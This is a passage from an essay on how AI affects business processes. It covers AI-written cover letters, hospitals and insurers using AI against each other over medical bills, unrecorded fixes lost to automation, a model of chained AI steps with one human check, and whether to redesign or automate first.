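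Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labor platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between how well a letter matched and whether the worker got a callback fell by 52 percent. Employers relied more on work histories, which is probably bad for newcomers who have none. This is another case of technology disrupting a process that was not obviously broken.

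In US medical billing, hospitals and insurers are both automating. *The “AI vs AI” Era of Medical Claims* describes hospitals using AI to turn doctors' visits into notes and then into billing codes, and insurers using their own AI to review the bills before they approve, delay or deny payment. According to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million. HCA's finance chief has called its use of AI a response to insurers' growing denials and underpayments (PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*).

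The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimates that a sharp rise in complex diagnoses added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025, and blames AI coding tools for part of the rise. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the patient's main reason for treatment, such as anemia after major bowel surgery. Software can find such a condition from a single laboratory result, and adding it can move the bill into a higher-paying category. The association found no matching change in the care patients received.

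The American Hospital Association says the analysis lacks context, and the companies that make the billing tools blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*). The insurers have an interest in a high figure. Some of these patients presumably did have anemia that a busy human coder would have missed, in which case the old bills were too low. The $942 million is also mostly a transfer from insurers to hospitals, so it doesn't measure waste.

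The waste is what both sides spend to win the argument. Suppose a hospital and an insurer each buy software for $5 million. The hospital collects $20 million more through fuller coding, then loses $20 million to the insurer's stricter reviews. Both are $5 million worse off, but neither can safely stop, because the other would then take the $20 million. PHTI, a health technology institute, warns that automation by both sides could increase activity without lowering costs. A report described by TechTarget reaches a similar conclusion about prior authorization, in which doctors need an insurer's approval before treatment, and recommends redesigning the process. A hospital would need insurers' agreement to do that.

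Overwhelming a filter can also improve a process. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of private Medicare plans in which nearly 82 percent of appeals against denied authorizations succeeded, but patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of denials. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the success rate would fall if AI wrote an appeal for everyone. Many of the extra appeals would still be justified, though, because the effort of appealing now keeps some patients from getting treatment they are entitled to.

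### Repairs nobody wrote down

Heaton argues that employees spend much of their energy cleaning up after messy processes and compensating for broken handoffs, and that managers who look only at dashboards don't notice. Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 invoices a month, of which 40 contain an error. She quietly corrects 30 of them, so the firm's records show 10 errors, or 1 percent. If an agent replaces her and follows the written procedure perfectly, it will pay all 40, and errors will quadruple. The firm also loses someone who could have explained which supplier sends the bad invoices.

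An AI agent can do better than O2's scripts, which shipped several iPhones to one excited customer. It might notice that five identical orders within a minute are odd and ask about them. It might also learn some corrections from examples, because the payment records contain the clerk's corrected amounts even though the manual doesn't mention them. But it can't learn from a phone call that nobody recorded. An agent free to depart from the procedure may also do so in the wrong place, for example by skipping a fraud check that looks redundant.

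BCG's trial period is a practical way to find these repairs. If the agent only makes recommendations while the clerk keeps working, the firm can examine every invoice on which they disagree. Some disagreements will come from mistakes by the agent or the clerk, but others will reveal a rule that nobody had written down.

### Cheaper redesign

AI can also make a process easier to redesign by helping a firm work out what the process is, which would weaken the entrenchment claim. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to put the tasks of different occupations in order. The method recovered much of the true order when tested on processes documented by practitioners and on logs that software had recorded while people worked. That would give a firm a quick first draft of its process map, but the draft would miss the semi-official routes that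 Huising's teams discovered, unless those routes left a trace in the records.

Firms can also use AI to write the new software. The hypothetical firm described earlier turned down an improvement worth $100,000 because changing its software would cost $150,000. That cost might consist of $60,000 for programming, $50,000 for testing and $40,000 for getting several departments to agree. If AI cuts the programming cost by three quarters, the change costs $105,000, and the firm still turns it down. If AI also halves the cost of testing, the change costs $80,000, and the firm goes ahead. Faster programming alone may therefore do little to reduce entrenchment, and it would not have fixed the weak oversight at Birmingham.

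AI could keep old software in use longer. If an agent can operate an old purchasing system through its user interface, managers have less reason to replace it.

### Models that improve during the project

Pacific Bell's redesign was expected to take up to three years to roll out. AI models change so much in that time that a firm could finish a redesign based on model abilities that are long out of date.

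In *Grappling with the Bitter Lesson* (2025), Tim O'Reilly describes this problem at his own company, which sells technical books and courses. Customers wanted training matched to particular jobs. The company planned to list the skills for each job and level, have several AI models and human experts check the lists, and connect them to tens of thousands of books and videos. The long schedule alarmed O'Reilly, so he tried asking ChatGPT directly. It listed the skills needed to use a piece of software, assessed a stranger's programming from his public code, and judged how well he would fit a job at OpenAI. O'Reilly told his team to build on what the model could already do, and they made a prototype that lists skills on demand.

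He judged the answers himself, so it isn't clear how accurate they were. Even with the better model, the company still had to reorganize its staff, work out how to pay authors when customers read an AI summary instead of a book, and reassure customers who worried about AI evaluating their employees. A firm can reasonably postpone detailed maps that the next model may make unnecessary, but it has much less reason to postpone cleaning up its supplier records or dropping pointless approvals, since these help with any model.

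### Chains of steps with one human check

Demirer and colleagues offer a theory of why the order of steps matters more with AI. If a person has to check every step that AI performs, much of the time saved goes on checking. But AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person then checks only the final result. If any step fails, the AI has to repeat the whole chain. The expected human time is

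t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the chance that AI succeeds at one step.

Their main example is a data scientist whose job has five steps. With invented times in minutes, it might look like this:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with check | Chance of success | Expected time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define the question | 60 | 40 | 40% | 100 |
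| Find the data | 60 | 36 | 90% | 40 |
| Analyze the data | 80 | 60 | 60% | 100 |
| Draft the report | 90 | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| Present the findings | 60 | 45 | 30% | 150 |

The job takes 350 minutes by hand. If each step is done by whichever is faster, a person or AI, then AI does the data search and the report, and the total falls to 270 minutes. But if AI does the three middle steps as a chain, they take 27 / (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9), or about 56 minutes, and the total falls to 176 minutes. AI does the analysis in this case, even though a person is faster at that step alone, because giving it to a person would break the chain.

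If an old rule requires the data scientist to check the analysis and then a manager to approve it before anyone drafts the report, the best arrangement takes about 261 minutes, plus the manager's time. A pointless approval adds an extra 85 minutes beyond the time it takes to sign because it splits the chain, whereas in a paper process it wasted only the signing time. The theory therefore gives a new reason to expect lower returns from automating a badly designed process, and to remove useless approvals first.

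The theory assumes that the person checking the report will notice if the analysis is wrong. In this example, more than half of the attempts at the chain fail. If the checker misses one failed attempt in ten, almost 10 percent of the accepted reports will be wrong. With separate checks on the data search and the report, and an analysis done correctly by hand, about 2 percent would be wrong. For this reason, some approvals that break a chain are worth keeping.

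Demirer and colleagues found patterns that fit the theory. AI tends to perform adjacent steps rather than scattered ones. When similar steps appear in different processes, AI is more likely to do the ones whose neighboring steps it also does. Among processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where the suitable steps are scattered use less AI. The data show where people use AI, but not whether chains of AI steps saved money or whether anyone redesigned a process to create them.

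The theory also implies that better AI may bring little benefit until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, after which further improvements bring benefits faster. Demirer and colleagues connect this with the J-curve. But better AI never raises a firm's costs in their model, so the model can explain a slow start but not a fall in performance.

### Redesign first, automate first, or do both together

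BCG argues for redesigning a process before automating it, using an example from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. A bank could use AI to speed up each of the five steps in its loan process, or it could approve low-risk loans at once, have AI and a person review medium-risk ones, and send only high-risk loans to an analyst for a full review. BCG reports that sorting cases at the start cut the number needing full review by more than 60 percent at a large American insurer. But BCG sells this kind of work, and it doesn't report whether the decisions were as good as before. The argument for redesigning first is strongest when the old process contains unnecessary steps, or bad data that an agent would act on before anyone noticed.

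Automating first brings savings sooner. Suppose AI can speed up the existing process after two months, at a cost of $40,000, and save $10,000 a month. A redesign would take a year and then save $40,000 a month. Automating now saves $100,000 in the ten months before the redesign is ready, a net gain of $60,000, even if the firm then discards the first system. A two-month delay to the redesign would cancel that gain, since each month of delay costs $30,000 in lost savings. But if the redesign fails, as many did in the 1990s, the firm still has a system that works. Early use also shows where work piles up, as it did at Spotify.

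The best argument for redesigning a process and introducing agents at the same time is that each change can be worth little without the other, as with the quick-change machines and short production runs in the hypothetical factory. People also can't know which steps an agent handles well until they try it on real work. In MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan recommend redesigning a small number of valuable processes around agents, because each one takes a substantial investment. Davenport and Short gave similar advice in 1990. Making both changes together demands more of managers than either alternative, and if results improve, managers may not know which change helped.

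For most firms, the best default seems to be a small trial that changes the work and the technology together. Automating first is reasonable when customers want the task done, mistakes are easy to see, and the firm can switch the tool off. Redesign should come first when the process rewards the wrong thing or relies on bad data, because an agent could do a lot of damage quickly.

### Which older lessons carry over

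| Older lesson | Does it carry over? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology pays more when firms arrange work to suit it | Yes | Scattered steps and needless approvals prevent AI from working in chains |
| Speeding up one step can just move the backlog | Yes | AI writes code faster than people can review it |
| Automation can remove repairs that nobody wrote down | Yes | Agents can spot some oddities, but they lack knowledge that nobody recorded |
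| One firm's gain can be another's loss | Yes | Hospitals and insurers both pay for AI to argue over the same bills |
| A firm must write down its process first | In part | An agent can learn from examples, but the firm still has to define good results |
| A failed project is expensive and hard to reverse | In part | Chatbots are easy to cancel, but connected agents and lost staff are harder to replace |
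| Software makes a process harder to change | In part | AI makes programming cheaper, but departments still have to agree |
| Firms should adopt the software's standard process | Mostly no | A general-purpose agent has no standard purchasing process to adopt |
| Firms should redesign everything at once | No | The evidence was weak in the 1990s, and models now change during a long project |
| Large benefits take decades to arrive | No | Even electricity paid off sooner where it was cheap, and most AI needs no new buildings |
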